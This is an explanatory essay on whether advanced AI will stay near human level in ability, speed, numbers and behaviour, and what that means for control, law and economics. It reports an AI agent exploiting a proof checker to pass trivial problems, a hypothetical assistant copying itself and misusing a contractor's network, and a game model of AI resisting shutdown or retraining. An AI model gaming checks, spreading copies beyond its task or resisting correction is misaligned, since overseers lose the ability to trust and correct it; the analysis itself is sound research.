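# The assumption that advanced AI stays near human level, and what it does to AGI strategy

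## What it means to assume that AI stays near human level

The near-human assumption is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will stay close to people in ability, speed, number or behaviour. Economists, lawyers and strategists often rely on it without stating it, because the institutions they know (markets, courts, treaties) developed among people. If AI stays close enough to people, those institutions may also work for AI. How close it must stay depends on the institution.

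Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider a company whose AI has somewhat different goals from its own. The company does best to switch the AI off or retrain it, and the AI, if it can plan, does best to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best to attack, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. People could then give an AI computing power in exchange for, say, a cure for a cancer, and go on making such trades for years. A contract against destroying the other side would not work, since nobody would be left to enforce it. But trade can keep the peace, because once each side expects a long run of trades, it would lose more by attacking than it would gain.

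Contracts between humans and AI work only if each side has something the other wants and courts can enforce the agreement. An AI that resembles a skilled employee could meet these conditions, because it is a single party with assets a court can seize, and it works slowly enough for a judge to step in before the damage from a breach spreads. A million copies of that AI, each working a hundred times faster, might not meet them, even though no copy is any smarter. The court would have to work out which copies signed, a breach could be over before anyone filed a claim, and the copies together might gain more from fighting than from trading.

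Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, also take up the counting problem with another law professor, Yonathan Arbel. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies work with AIs from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because something in the group has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs no longer exist, the rest insist that they followed their instructions, and it is unclear even how many actors there were.

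### Four parts that can fail separately

The employee and the million copies differ only in speed and number. A claim that AI will stay "near human" should therefore be split into four claims, about the ability of a single system, its speed, the number of systems, and their behaviour.

Ability is how well one system does a task, however long it takes. Much economic reasoning depends on AI's ability, since what people can still sell depends on what AI does badly, though this dependence is weaker than it looks. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still trade with an AI that is better at everything. Their argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when their relative costs differ.

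Speed is separate from ability, so a system can be capable but slow, or fast but less capable. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) leaves speed off its list of ten cognitive faculties and recommends measuring it alongside them, because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on how a system thinks. In *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, scored ten out of ten for mathematics but three out of ten for speed on tests adapted from human psychology. It read, wrote and calculated quickly but was slow with images and sound. Fast systems are the greater worry for any plan that relies on human review, because a supervisor who can keep up with an ordinary analyst could not keep up with one who produces a year of memos in a day.

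The number of AIs depends on copyability. Anyone who holds a trained AI can duplicate it exactly and run as many instances at once as the hardware allows. Training another surgeon takes years, but a company can start another instance of an AI as soon as it has a free computer. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that a copy can include the original's memory as well as its program, and that operators can pause an instance and restore it later. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, adds that developers can merge what separate neural networks have learned, which has no human counterpart.

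How much a large number of AIs can do also depends on how well they work together. The economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes individual ability from cooperation. An AI is "supercompetent" if it beats every human in every productive domain. It is "supercooperative" if the output per member of an all-AI firm increases without limit as the firm grows. The definitions allow an AI to be supercooperative without being supercompetent.

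Behaviour covers motives, responses to incentives, and norms. It matters most for AI agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. Aguirre places AI on a spectrum from passive tools, which supply information for a person to act on, to autonomous agents. The law can regulate the user of a passive tool instead of the tool itself. For agents, Arbel and colleagues want the law to apply to the AI directly. They reason that a competent agent will not commit an offence if the penalty would set back its goal more than the offence would advance it. This reasoning is carried over from people and companies, and it assumes that the penalty falls on the agent that chose the act. If an agent has many copies, the penalty may fall on a different copy and so fail to deter the offence.

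Human intuition about how AI will behave may be unreliable, and there is some evidence for this. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) contrasts a procrastinating student, who works harder after a bad grade, with a model that repeatedly failed at a chess problem. The model was a strong programmer and had already loaded chess software that could have checked its answers, yet it did not change its approach. A person with those skills probably would have. This is one model on one task, and a later release may well fix it. The more general claim is that people predict how an AI will behave on a new task by asking what a person with its record would do, and that this method gives badly wrong predictions.

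The parts of this assumption can fail separately or together. AI's abilities could stay within human limits while cheap copies flood the labour market, and an AI far cleverer than any person could still respond to fines much as a corporation does.

### AGI, superintelligence and the human range

The human range on a task is the span of performance from a beginner to the best person. Burnell and colleagues propose to place an AI in this range by giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and measuring what share of those adults the AI outperforms. They concede that such a sample will miss the extremes. An AI at the 99th percentile may therefore still be well below the best person.

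Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed threshold. Genewein and colleagues set it at roughly the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter, whose definition Salib and Goldstein adopt, defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, includes among the rival targets "high-level machine intelligence", which many expert surveys use to mean AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Aguirre sets a much higher threshold for "full" AGI, requiring a system to perform at or above top expert level on essentially every cognitive task, and grants that no human meets this standard.

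A prediction that AI will "level off at AGI" could mean that it stops at the ability of an average adult or at the combined ability of the world's best specialists. Only the first is near human level in any ordinary sense. The term AGI is therefore best reserved for a system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks.

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms individual people and large groups of experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Programs that excel in one field, such as the Go player AlphaGo, do not qualify. Genewein and colleagues propose that a superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. This standard combines ability with speed. It also involves number, because they allow a single superintelligence to consist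 of millions of instances. Copies of an AI that is only as good as an expert might then together form a superintelligence, even though no single copy exceeds human level. Nobody knows whether they would, because it is not yet clear how the ability of such a group grows with its size.

### Why "human level" is hard to pin down

Aguirre objects to the phrase for two reasons. First, people differ enormously at any given kind of mental work, so there is no single level to match. Second, intelligence has many dimensions, so an AI that reaches the human level on some of them will be far above it on others and below it on the rest. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that even a fixed, representative human would be a poor standard of generality, because human competence is an adaptation to a narrow set of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also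 rejects human performance as the natural reference point and proposes measuring how fast a system learns new skills.

The usual word for an uneven ability profile is jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, show how to put a number on it. For each task, take the AI's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread:

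z = (x − μ) / σ

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z-values across tasks, with each z-value capped at ±3 so that one extreme result cannot dominate the rest. J is zero if an AI is better than people by the same margin on every task, or worse by the same margin on every task.

Their worked example uses two tests. On a competition mathematics exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of the expert human baseline. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 1.02 standard deviations below the human average, roughly the bottom 16%. The mean of the two scores is 0.49, so "slightly above human level" would be a correct but useless summary. J is 1.50. For the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, the mean rose to 1.38 and J fell to 0.91 because the visual score had moved closer to the mathematics score. Two tests are too few to establish a trend, and Morris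 and colleagues use them only to illustrate the method.

People also have uneven abilities, which is why the method compares an AI with the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and why Morris and colleagues warn that "human-level" need not mean "human-like". They suspect, but have not tested, that the pattern also matters for jobs. A very jagged AI would leave gaps for people to fill, whereas a smooth one might change little until it became cheaper than human labour, and then replace workers wholesale.

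By late 2026 the gaps had become harder to see. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary tasks, such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated runs and close variants of the same task. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues built the test from tasks that at least one of five models had already failed, so the figures overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. They still show a kind of unreliability that most employers would find strange in a person with the same talents.

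In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) found that the remaining weaknesses of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were mostly in taste and judgment. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked the model to turn a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into an engaging website. Mollick found no major errors in the scholarship, but the first version of the site was joyless and the second was childish, and the model identified neither fault. Mollick judged the model "almost" AGI, under a definition that requires performing at the level of most human experts on most intellectual tasks done on a computer.

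This complicates the ability part of the near-human assumption. If AGI must match the typical person on most tasks, including those that are hard for AI, then the first AGI will already be superhuman at many others, as Genewein and colleagues expect. Perhaps no AI will ever be near human level at everything. Claims about ability therefore need to specify which tasks they cover and which people are the standard.

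### A forecast, a simplification or a lower bound

People also use the assumption in different ways. It can be a forecast that AI will reach roughly human level and stay there, at least long enough for a given plan to work, and evidence can refute that forecast.

The assumption can be a simplification in a model. *Organizing Intelligence* treats each type of human worker as a point in a space of abilities. The average abilities a firm could assemble by mixing these workers form a region of that space. An AI inside the region counts as "minimal AGI", and one that dominates the region counts as superintelligent. A theorist can study wages under minimal AGI without believing that AI will stay at that level, and the model itself lets AI improve along a path. But it is a mistake to quote a result for minimal AGI as a prediction about AI in general.

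The assumption can also be a lower bound on what AI will be able to do. Suppose an analyst shows that AGI could give every patient the advice of a competent doctor for a few cents. Stronger AI would not take that option away, so the conclusion holds even if the analyst has underestimated AI. But the analyst might also conclude that doctors will keep their incomes because the AI is no better than they are, or that hospital inspectors will catch its mistakes. Both of these conclusions depend on an upper limit to what AI can do, which a lower bound does not provide.

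Even when a lower bound correctly identifies an option that human-level AI would make available, people may not take it, particularly if a stronger system offers something more profitable. The option can also lose its value in a contest. Human-level AI may be able to defend a computer network against human-level attackers but be of little help against better ones. Disputes about near-human AI often come from confusing a lower bound with a forecast. Critics have read Carl Shulman's picture of a society with AGI as a forecast that superintelligence will not come, while defenders take it as an account of what AGI alone would make possible.

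Those who rely on some version of the assumption include economists who model AI as extra workers or ordinary capital, legal theorists who want to bring AI under contract and property law, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology". They do not all need the same parts of it. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would work without equal ability as long as trade remained worthwhile, but it depends on parties that a court can identify. Others reject a human ceiling, including Aguirre, who wants governments to prevent AI from passing human level, and Genewein and colleagues, who think a plateau near human intelligence is unlikely. The open questions are which of the four parts hold, on which tasks and for how long, and which plans would fail without them.

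## Theoretical arguments for and against a limit near human ability

Anyone who expects AI to stay near human level has to explain why it would stop there rather than lower or higher. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that many important tasks leave little room to improve on what people with good tools already achieve. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also raised the possibility that AI trained on human writing cannot get beyond human concepts. Both explanations concern how capable an AI can be, not how many AIs there will be, and a large group of human-level AIs might do what no single one could.

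### Comparing AI with people who use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They first reject the familiar picture that ranks species on a scale of intelligence, with superintelligent AI far above them all. They argue that intelligence has no clear definition that works across species, let alone one that fits on a single scale. They think the debate should be about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment.

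People get most of their power from tools. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and technology let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in this sense people are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors. They see AI as another tool, so they compare it with people who use it, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

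Narayanan and Kapoor allow an exception for speed. In chess, a person working with a computer can do little better than play the computer's moves. But they think few real tasks resemble chess. When a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge overall.

This comparison is flawed because a person who can consult an AI can also copy its answer. People with AI will therefore rarely do worse than the AI alone, as long as they know when to defer to it and have time to ask. This holds even in chess, where the person contributes nothing. Measuring how much the person adds would be more informative. Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence in roughly this way, as a system that does about as well alone as with a large group of people helping. They chose another definition,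 partly because people would still have to direct such a system towards results they find worthwhile. Researchers could still use the idea to test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim one task at a time.

### Irreducible error

The essay also argues that the tasks themselves limit performance. Chance affects many outcomes, so even a perfect forecaster would make some errors. Narayanan and Kapoor call this irreducible error and think that people are already close to the limit it sets in many fields. They make two predictions that experiments can test. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams using simple automated tools, and they expect the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

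A little algebra shows why the argument is plausible for forecasting. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term. If q is 0.7, the second term is 0.21, and someone who forecasts 0.6 can expect a score of 0.22. A perfect forecaster would improve on this by only 0.01.

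But q depends on what the forecaster knows. A candidate might have a 70% chance of winning given the polls, and a 95% chance given the polls plus every local news report from the past year. The second term would then fall from 0.21 to about 0.05. An AI that can read far more than a team of people may therefore have less irreducible error than the team. How much less depends on how useful the extra reading is, and for elections it may not help much.

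The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, accepts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that some forecasting error is irreducible, but it sees no reason why the limit should fall at the human level. Like Aguirre, it doubts that there is a single human level. The best forecaster in a village of a hundred people would lose to the best in a city of a million, who would lose to the best in the world. Methods also improve. An observer in 1980 might have taken professional pundits to be the limit. By 2010, the apparent limit would have been "superforecasters", the unusually accurate amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and by 2020 it would have been teams of them. The group adds that evolution never selected people for accuracy in forecasting contests.

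This history is a good reason not to treat the current record as the limit, but it does not show how much room is left. Each improvement could be smaller than the last, approaching a limit just above the best human teams. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may be nearer to its theoretical maximum than most fields.

The group has a stronger reply to the claim that superintelligence is an incoherent idea. It cites a 2017 parody that uses the usual objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a person. Size, like intelligence, has several dimensions, and it is hard to say whether a very long, thin snake is bigger than a human, but a jumbo jet is still bigger than a human. The parody does not address Narayanan and Kapoor's point about power, which could be correct even if superintelligence is a coherent concept.

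The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the world. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, took hours to master chess, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety concerns, which limited how quickly developers could collect experience on real roads. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning in the real world cannot inherently take two decades. It argues that the cars learned slowly because they needed far more data than a person does, and that future systems may need less. This seems right for driving but is less convincing for drug trials or economic policy, which Narayanan and Kapoor also use as examples, because an experiment on people takes time no matter who designs it.

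### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim now

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they do not expect progress to stop at the world they describe. Much of their case is about preventing a sequence in which more capable AI acquires more power and people then lose control of it. They want to stop this at the first step by keeping capable systems from acquiring power. Their methods include audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and the security principle of "least privilege", which gives each system only the access it needs for its task.

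Their view of human ability still matters because they expect control to be much easier if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. The AI Futures Project agrees that such methods suit a period when AI is close to human level, and that they might work indefinitely if AI never became more capable or more agentic. But it expects that period to be short. The two sides therefore disagree about control largely because they disagree about how long AI will stay near human level.

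In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put more weight on limits outside the AI. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, and that an AI cannot remove the obstacles to deployment by improving its own design. They say this would remain true even under recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

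Narayanan (2026) put an explicit condition on the "normal technology" framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, saying that it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. Narayanan does not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone suddenly out of work, and hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI together. These views require slow adoption and institutions that keep people in charge, but they don't require AI to stay near human ability, so citing "normal technology" as evidence for a plateau is a mistake.

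### Why human level would be an odd place to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *The Problem* that human ability is not a ceiling. Evolution could not make human brains much larger because that would have required a wider birth canal, which would have made it harder to walk upright. AI developers can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can redesign an AI directly. MIRI also cites the game of Go, where AI went within about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

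Fast transistors show that machines can be fast, but a fast system can still make stupid mistakes. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn from a huge number of games against itself, but most work is not like that. The birth canal is better evidence about ability, because if the shape of the pelvis partly determined the size of the human brain, there is no reason to expect machines to stop at human ability.

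MIRI concludes only that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best scientists for a long time. That is compatible with a three-year plateau, which could matter a great deal for safety research or negotiations between governments.

Besides exact copying and shared learning, Genewein and colleagues list other advantages of digital systems. An AI can read several books in seconds. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and with more computing power it can reason faster or follow more lines of thought in parallel. Operators can move it to better hardware, perhaps even while it is running. People benefit from faster computers too, but all these advantages grow with computing power, so Genewein and colleagues expect the gap to widen.

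Digital machines may also have some disadvantages compared with brains. Analogue computation, which brains use, could in principle need less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has suggested that people think in deep abstractions because they can take in and give out information only slowly. A machine without that constraint may never need to form such abstractions.

### The abstraction barrier

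One of the strongest theoretical arguments for a limit near human ability is that AI trained mainly on human writing can absorb and recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* with Genewein and colleagues (June 2026, later revised), proposes this on philosophical grounds. He argues that a computer manipulates symbols, which an agent with experience must first connect to the physical world. If this "abstraction barrier" exists, AI may surpass people only in speed and memory, and single systems could level off around human level.

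Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment. Suppose a modern model were trained on as much text as today's models get, but the text contained only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could arrive at general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test of whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. In 2025 he thought the answer was clearly no.

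The pre-Newtonian test is unfair because no person alive before Newton could have passed it either. Physicists needed more than two centuries, many generations of researchers and many measurements. A fair test would give the AI comparable resources, including instruments and the chance to build on earlier results. A single model that fails with nothing but old books lacks something that humanity as a whole has, but it could still be as good as a typical physicist. Hassabis's version is fairer, but its standard is Einstein, who was at the very top of the human range.

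The mathematical results of 2026 rule out one version of the barrier, because they show that an AI that only recombines human concepts can evidently still do things that the best mathematicians had failed to do for decades. AI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and it proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) adds the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and other comparable problems.

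The results do not rule out the barrier as Lerchner states it, because people had posed the problems and defined the terms used in them. Genewein and colleagues follow the philosopher Margaret Boden in distinguishing exploratory creativity, which finds new things within an existing way of thinking, from transformative creativity, which creates a new way of thinking. They class AI's new proofs and its inventive moves in Go mostly as exploratory or as new combinations of familiar ideas. The boundary is not sharp, because mathematicians often make progress on a hard problem by inventing a definition, and a sufficiently useful definition is a new concept.

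The claim that there is a barrier also risks becoming unfalsifiable, because a critic can always describe an AI's idea, after the fact, as a recombination of old ones. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about sceptics who name a feat that would change their minds and then, once AI achieves it, name a harder one. Defenders of the barrier can avoid this by choosing a test in advance, as Hassabis did.

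Braverman thinks mathematicians should ask what they want to happen to their field instead of what will happen to it. Aaronson, introducing the piece, describes the power to decide which mathematics is interesting as a last stronghold for people. This is a claim about who should decide, and it doesn't support a limit on AI's ability. People could keep that power even if AI had excellent taste in problems, just as a patron can choose what to commission without painting better than the artist.

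If the barrier is real, an AI limited by it would probably be far better than people at proving theorems but worse than the best people at founding new sciences. Few would describe such an AI as near human level.

### The other bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues discuss six further obstacles to progress and leave open how important each one is. The near-human assumption also depends on whether an obstacle would stop AI at human level in particular.

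A shortage of money, energy or chips could limit AI at any level of ability. So could the time that large systems lose moving data between chips, which already reduces the benefit of adding more chips. If neural networks turn out to be the wrong method, AI will more likely stop below human level than at it. Research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out, but there is no reason why this should stop progress just as AI reaches human level.

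Data is more closely tied to human level, because high-quality human text mostly records what people already know how to do. Developers may also run out of such text this decade. Models can produce new text, but a model that trains on its own unfiltered output tends to get worse. AlphaZero avoids this problem by searching for moves better than its first guess, training on them, and then searching again from a better starting point. Developers can do something similar wherever they can tell a better answer from a worse one.

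Evaluation is often difficult, and of the six, this difficulty has the clearest connection to human level. Developers improve what they can measure. Once an AI is better than the experts, developers can no longer check its answers against theirs, and people cannot judge its work fast enough. Automatic tests scale better but have bugs. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a flaw in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

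The evaluation problem is much smaller in fields where a computer can check the answer. For example, a sound proof checker can verify a proof that no person could have found. The problem is worse in business strategy, public policy and literary taste. It would therefore tend to keep AI near human level in fields like these, while AI could go far beyond that level where computers can check the answers.

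Governments might also deliberately stop AI development near human level, as Aguirre wants them to. The assumption that AI stays near human level would then be only as reliable as the enforcement of the law that limits it. Genewein and colleagues point out that economic and military competition creates pressure to go further.

They conclude that, if AI reaches human level at all, a stall exactly there is implausible, because several of these obstacles would have to prove insurmountable. With low confidence, they think AI is more likely either to level off before reaching AGI or to pass fairly smoothly into weak superintelligence. This is persuasive, but the claim is easy to defend because it covers only a stall at exactly human level. Human ability varies widely on most tasks, so a plateau somewhere between the typical person and slightly above the best one is much less implausible than a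 stall at the median. The more important argument is about what would happen during such a plateau.

### If ability stops and numbers keep growing

If AI reached the ability of an average researcher and never improved, the number of such AIs would still depend on effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives yearly growth of 11.25 times, which they round down to 10.

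They compare this with the best-known example of research getting harder. Moore's law is the trend by which computer chips have improved exponentially for decades. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping it going now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the time needed to run 18 times as many AI researchers is

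t = log 18 / log g

With g = 10, this is 1.26 years, or about 15 months.

The tenfold figure includes rising spending, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, so their phrase "at the same cost" does not apply to it. On a fixed budget, only improvements in hardware and algorithms count. Together these give a factor of 4.5 a year, or 4 on the more cautious figure they use for the falling cost of running a given AI workload. At either rate, eighteen times as many AI researchers would cost the same after about two years. If algorithms also stop improving, only the hardware gains remain. The table shows each case for a company that begins with 1,000 AI researchers.

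| What keeps improving | Growth per year | Time until 18 times as many | Number after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only, fixed budget | 1.5× | 7.1 years | about 7,600 |
| Hardware and algorithms, fixed budget | 4× | 2.1 years | about 1 million |
| Hardware, algorithms and spending | 10× | 1.3 years | 100 million |

Even the slowest case is fast by human standards. Chip research grew about 7% a year, taking more than four decades to become 18 times as large. Some estimates are higher than those in the table. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, cited by Genewein and colleagues, estimate that the AI "population" grows about 25-fold a year.

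The figures could be too high for other reasons. They assume that each AI researcher keeps needing the same amount of computation, but better systems may need much more. Companies may use new hardware to train models instead of running copies. Exponential trends also don't last forever, and ten years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion, which is implausible. But the argument only requires growth to continue for two or three years, or seven if only hardware improves.

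A limit on ability would not slow this growth. It might even speed it up, since a company that cannot train a better model has more reason to make its existing one cheaper. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, if costs fall fourfold a year, work that takes a billion dollars of computation today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. Anyone who expects the number of AI workers to grow gradually therefore needs a reason to think that computation will stop getting cheaper and more plentiful, not just that individual systems will stop getting more capable.

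### From many workers to a superhuman group

Genewein and colleagues think that large enough groups of human-level AIs would probably be superhuman "at least in a quantitative sense", even though a million average researchers are not equivalent to one Einstein. Whether this is true depends on the kind of work the AIs are doing.

Human groups outperform individuals mainly because they can divide up the work and because their members know different things. Copies are very good for dividing up work. They may be poor at supplying variety, because they have the same training and probably the same blind spots. A standard result in statistics shows how much this could matter. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, their errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

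σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging the forecasts of a million forecasters reduces the variance of the error by a factor of a million if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging can only halve the variance, and ten forecasters are enough to get most of that reduction. Developers can give copies of an AI system different instructions or further training, but Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much a group of near-identical systems gains from this. They note that the gains from today's AI groups often come from working in parallel rather than from specialising.

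Larger groups are also harder to coordinate. Ten workers form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Human organisations deal with this by adding layers of management, which lose information and slow decisions. AIs can exchange information much faster, so an AI chief executive might talk to every employee directly. This should allow larger groups with fewer layers. They would still need to check and reconcile everyone's work, and the cheating at the simulated conference shows that bad ideas can also spread quickly.

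Some work also can't be divided or hurried. Suppose a team spends ten years on a research project, with six years of thinking that more workers could share, two of thinking in which each step depends on the one before, and two of waiting for experiments. A thousand copies of the team would finish in just over four years. If every copy also thought ten times as fast, the project would take about 2.2 years, nearly all spent waiting. At that point more copies would hardly help, unless they found a way to run fewer experiments or to run them at the same time.

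Genewein and colleagues call this waiting the "embodied bottleneck". Faster thinking does not speed up chemical reactions, and no computer can simulate a new organism or the weather precisely enough to replace observation for long. The group in the example is between four and five times faster than the original team, short of the tenfold speedup that Genewein and colleagues expect from a superintelligence. The same group might easily reach a tenfold speedup in pure mathematics, which involves almost no waiting. A large group of human-level AIs is therefore likely to become superhuman in some fields well before others, and drug development will probably not be among the first.

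### When the copies do AI research

AI research is an important case because AIs that succeed at it could remove the limit on ability. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways recursive self-improvement could work. AIs could write better algorithms and design better chips. They could produce proofs, software and worked solutions that later AIs learn from, much as people learn from textbooks. Or groups of AIs could specialise, use the resources they save to grow, and then specialise further.

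How fast this would go depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, but further improvements become harder to find. A simple model combines them in one equation for the level of AI technology A:

dA/dt = cA^k

Here c is a constant and k measures the strength of the feedback. If k is 1, growth is exponential. If k is less than 1, growing difficulty makes growth slower than exponential. If k is greater than 1, the growth rate keeps rising and A becomes infinite after a finite time. That cannot happen in reality, so growth would have to level off at some point, but A could increase greatly first. Nobody has a reliable estimate of k for fully automated AI research.

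Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there will be a single moment when self-improvement begins. AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect that reliance to keep growing gradually. They also question whether more research means more progress. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas are less likely to gain wide attention in fields that publish more papers. This could be a serious problem for a million automated researchers with similar tastes. The AI Futures Project agrees that the change will be gradual, but points out that exponential growth is also gradual and can still be dangerously fast.

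Self-improvement would also face delays, because large training runs take time and better chips require factories. These delays could stretch a transition from months to years, but they do not explain why it would stop at human ability. Human researchers have been improving AI for decades, and a human-level AI researcher could do the same work. For single systems to remain at human level indefinitely, human and AI researchers would all have to stop finding improvements at about the same time.

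## Economic models that treat AI as human-like labour or ordinary capital

If a company that starts with 1,000 AI researchers can run a million of them five years later, wages and output should change a lot, but economists' models give very different predictions of how. In one, productivity rises by less than 1% over a decade, while in another the economy nearly doubles every year. Wages end up above today's level in some models and too low to buy food in others. Much of the difference comes from how each model represents AI, a choice often described in only a sentence or two.

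### What "labour" and "capital" settle in advance

A growth model has a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one is

Y = Z L^(2/3) K^(1/3)

where Y is output, Z is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital, meaning machines, buildings and everything else productive that is not labour. The exponents give workers two thirds of all income. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output.

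Classifying AI as labour instead of capital reverses its predicted effect on wages. Suppose AI doubles whichever input it counts as. If AI counts as capital, output and wages both rise by 26%, because each worker has more equipment. If it counts as labour, output rises by 59% but wages fall by 21%, because more workers share the same equipment.

Treating AI as labour or capital also builds in assumptions that are not about production. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) sets out the usual division, in which people are agents who consume, supply labour and have preferences, while machines are objects that absorb investment and whose behaviour is part of the technology. An AI modelled as capital therefore has an owner and no purposes of its own. An AI modelled as labour produces but, unlike a human worker, does not consume or save, and its wage goes to whoever owns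 the computer. Both approaches assume that there is a definite quantity of AI and that someone enforces the owner's claim. Economists rarely state these assumptions because they hold well enough among people.

### From under 1% a decade to doubling every year

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, wrote the best-known low estimate, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024). It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the productivity gain is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affected 5% of tasks and made them 15% cheaper, the gain would be 0.75%. Acemoglu used studies of the AI of the time and estimated a gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years.

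This calculation is reasonable for an AI that helps with a few tasks, but the theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it gives no guidance about an AI that can do everything. Acemoglu seems to agree. He told Fortune (2026) that very large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, complains that the original paper takes for granted that no new technique will take AI far beyond the language models of its day, even though such models barely existed ten years earlier. He does not mind the assumption itself, but thinks the paper should have stated it in the first sentence.

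In the extreme scenario of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% below where they would have been without AI. Employment shifts to other occupations, where wages grow faster. Workers could not make this move if AI could do those jobs too.

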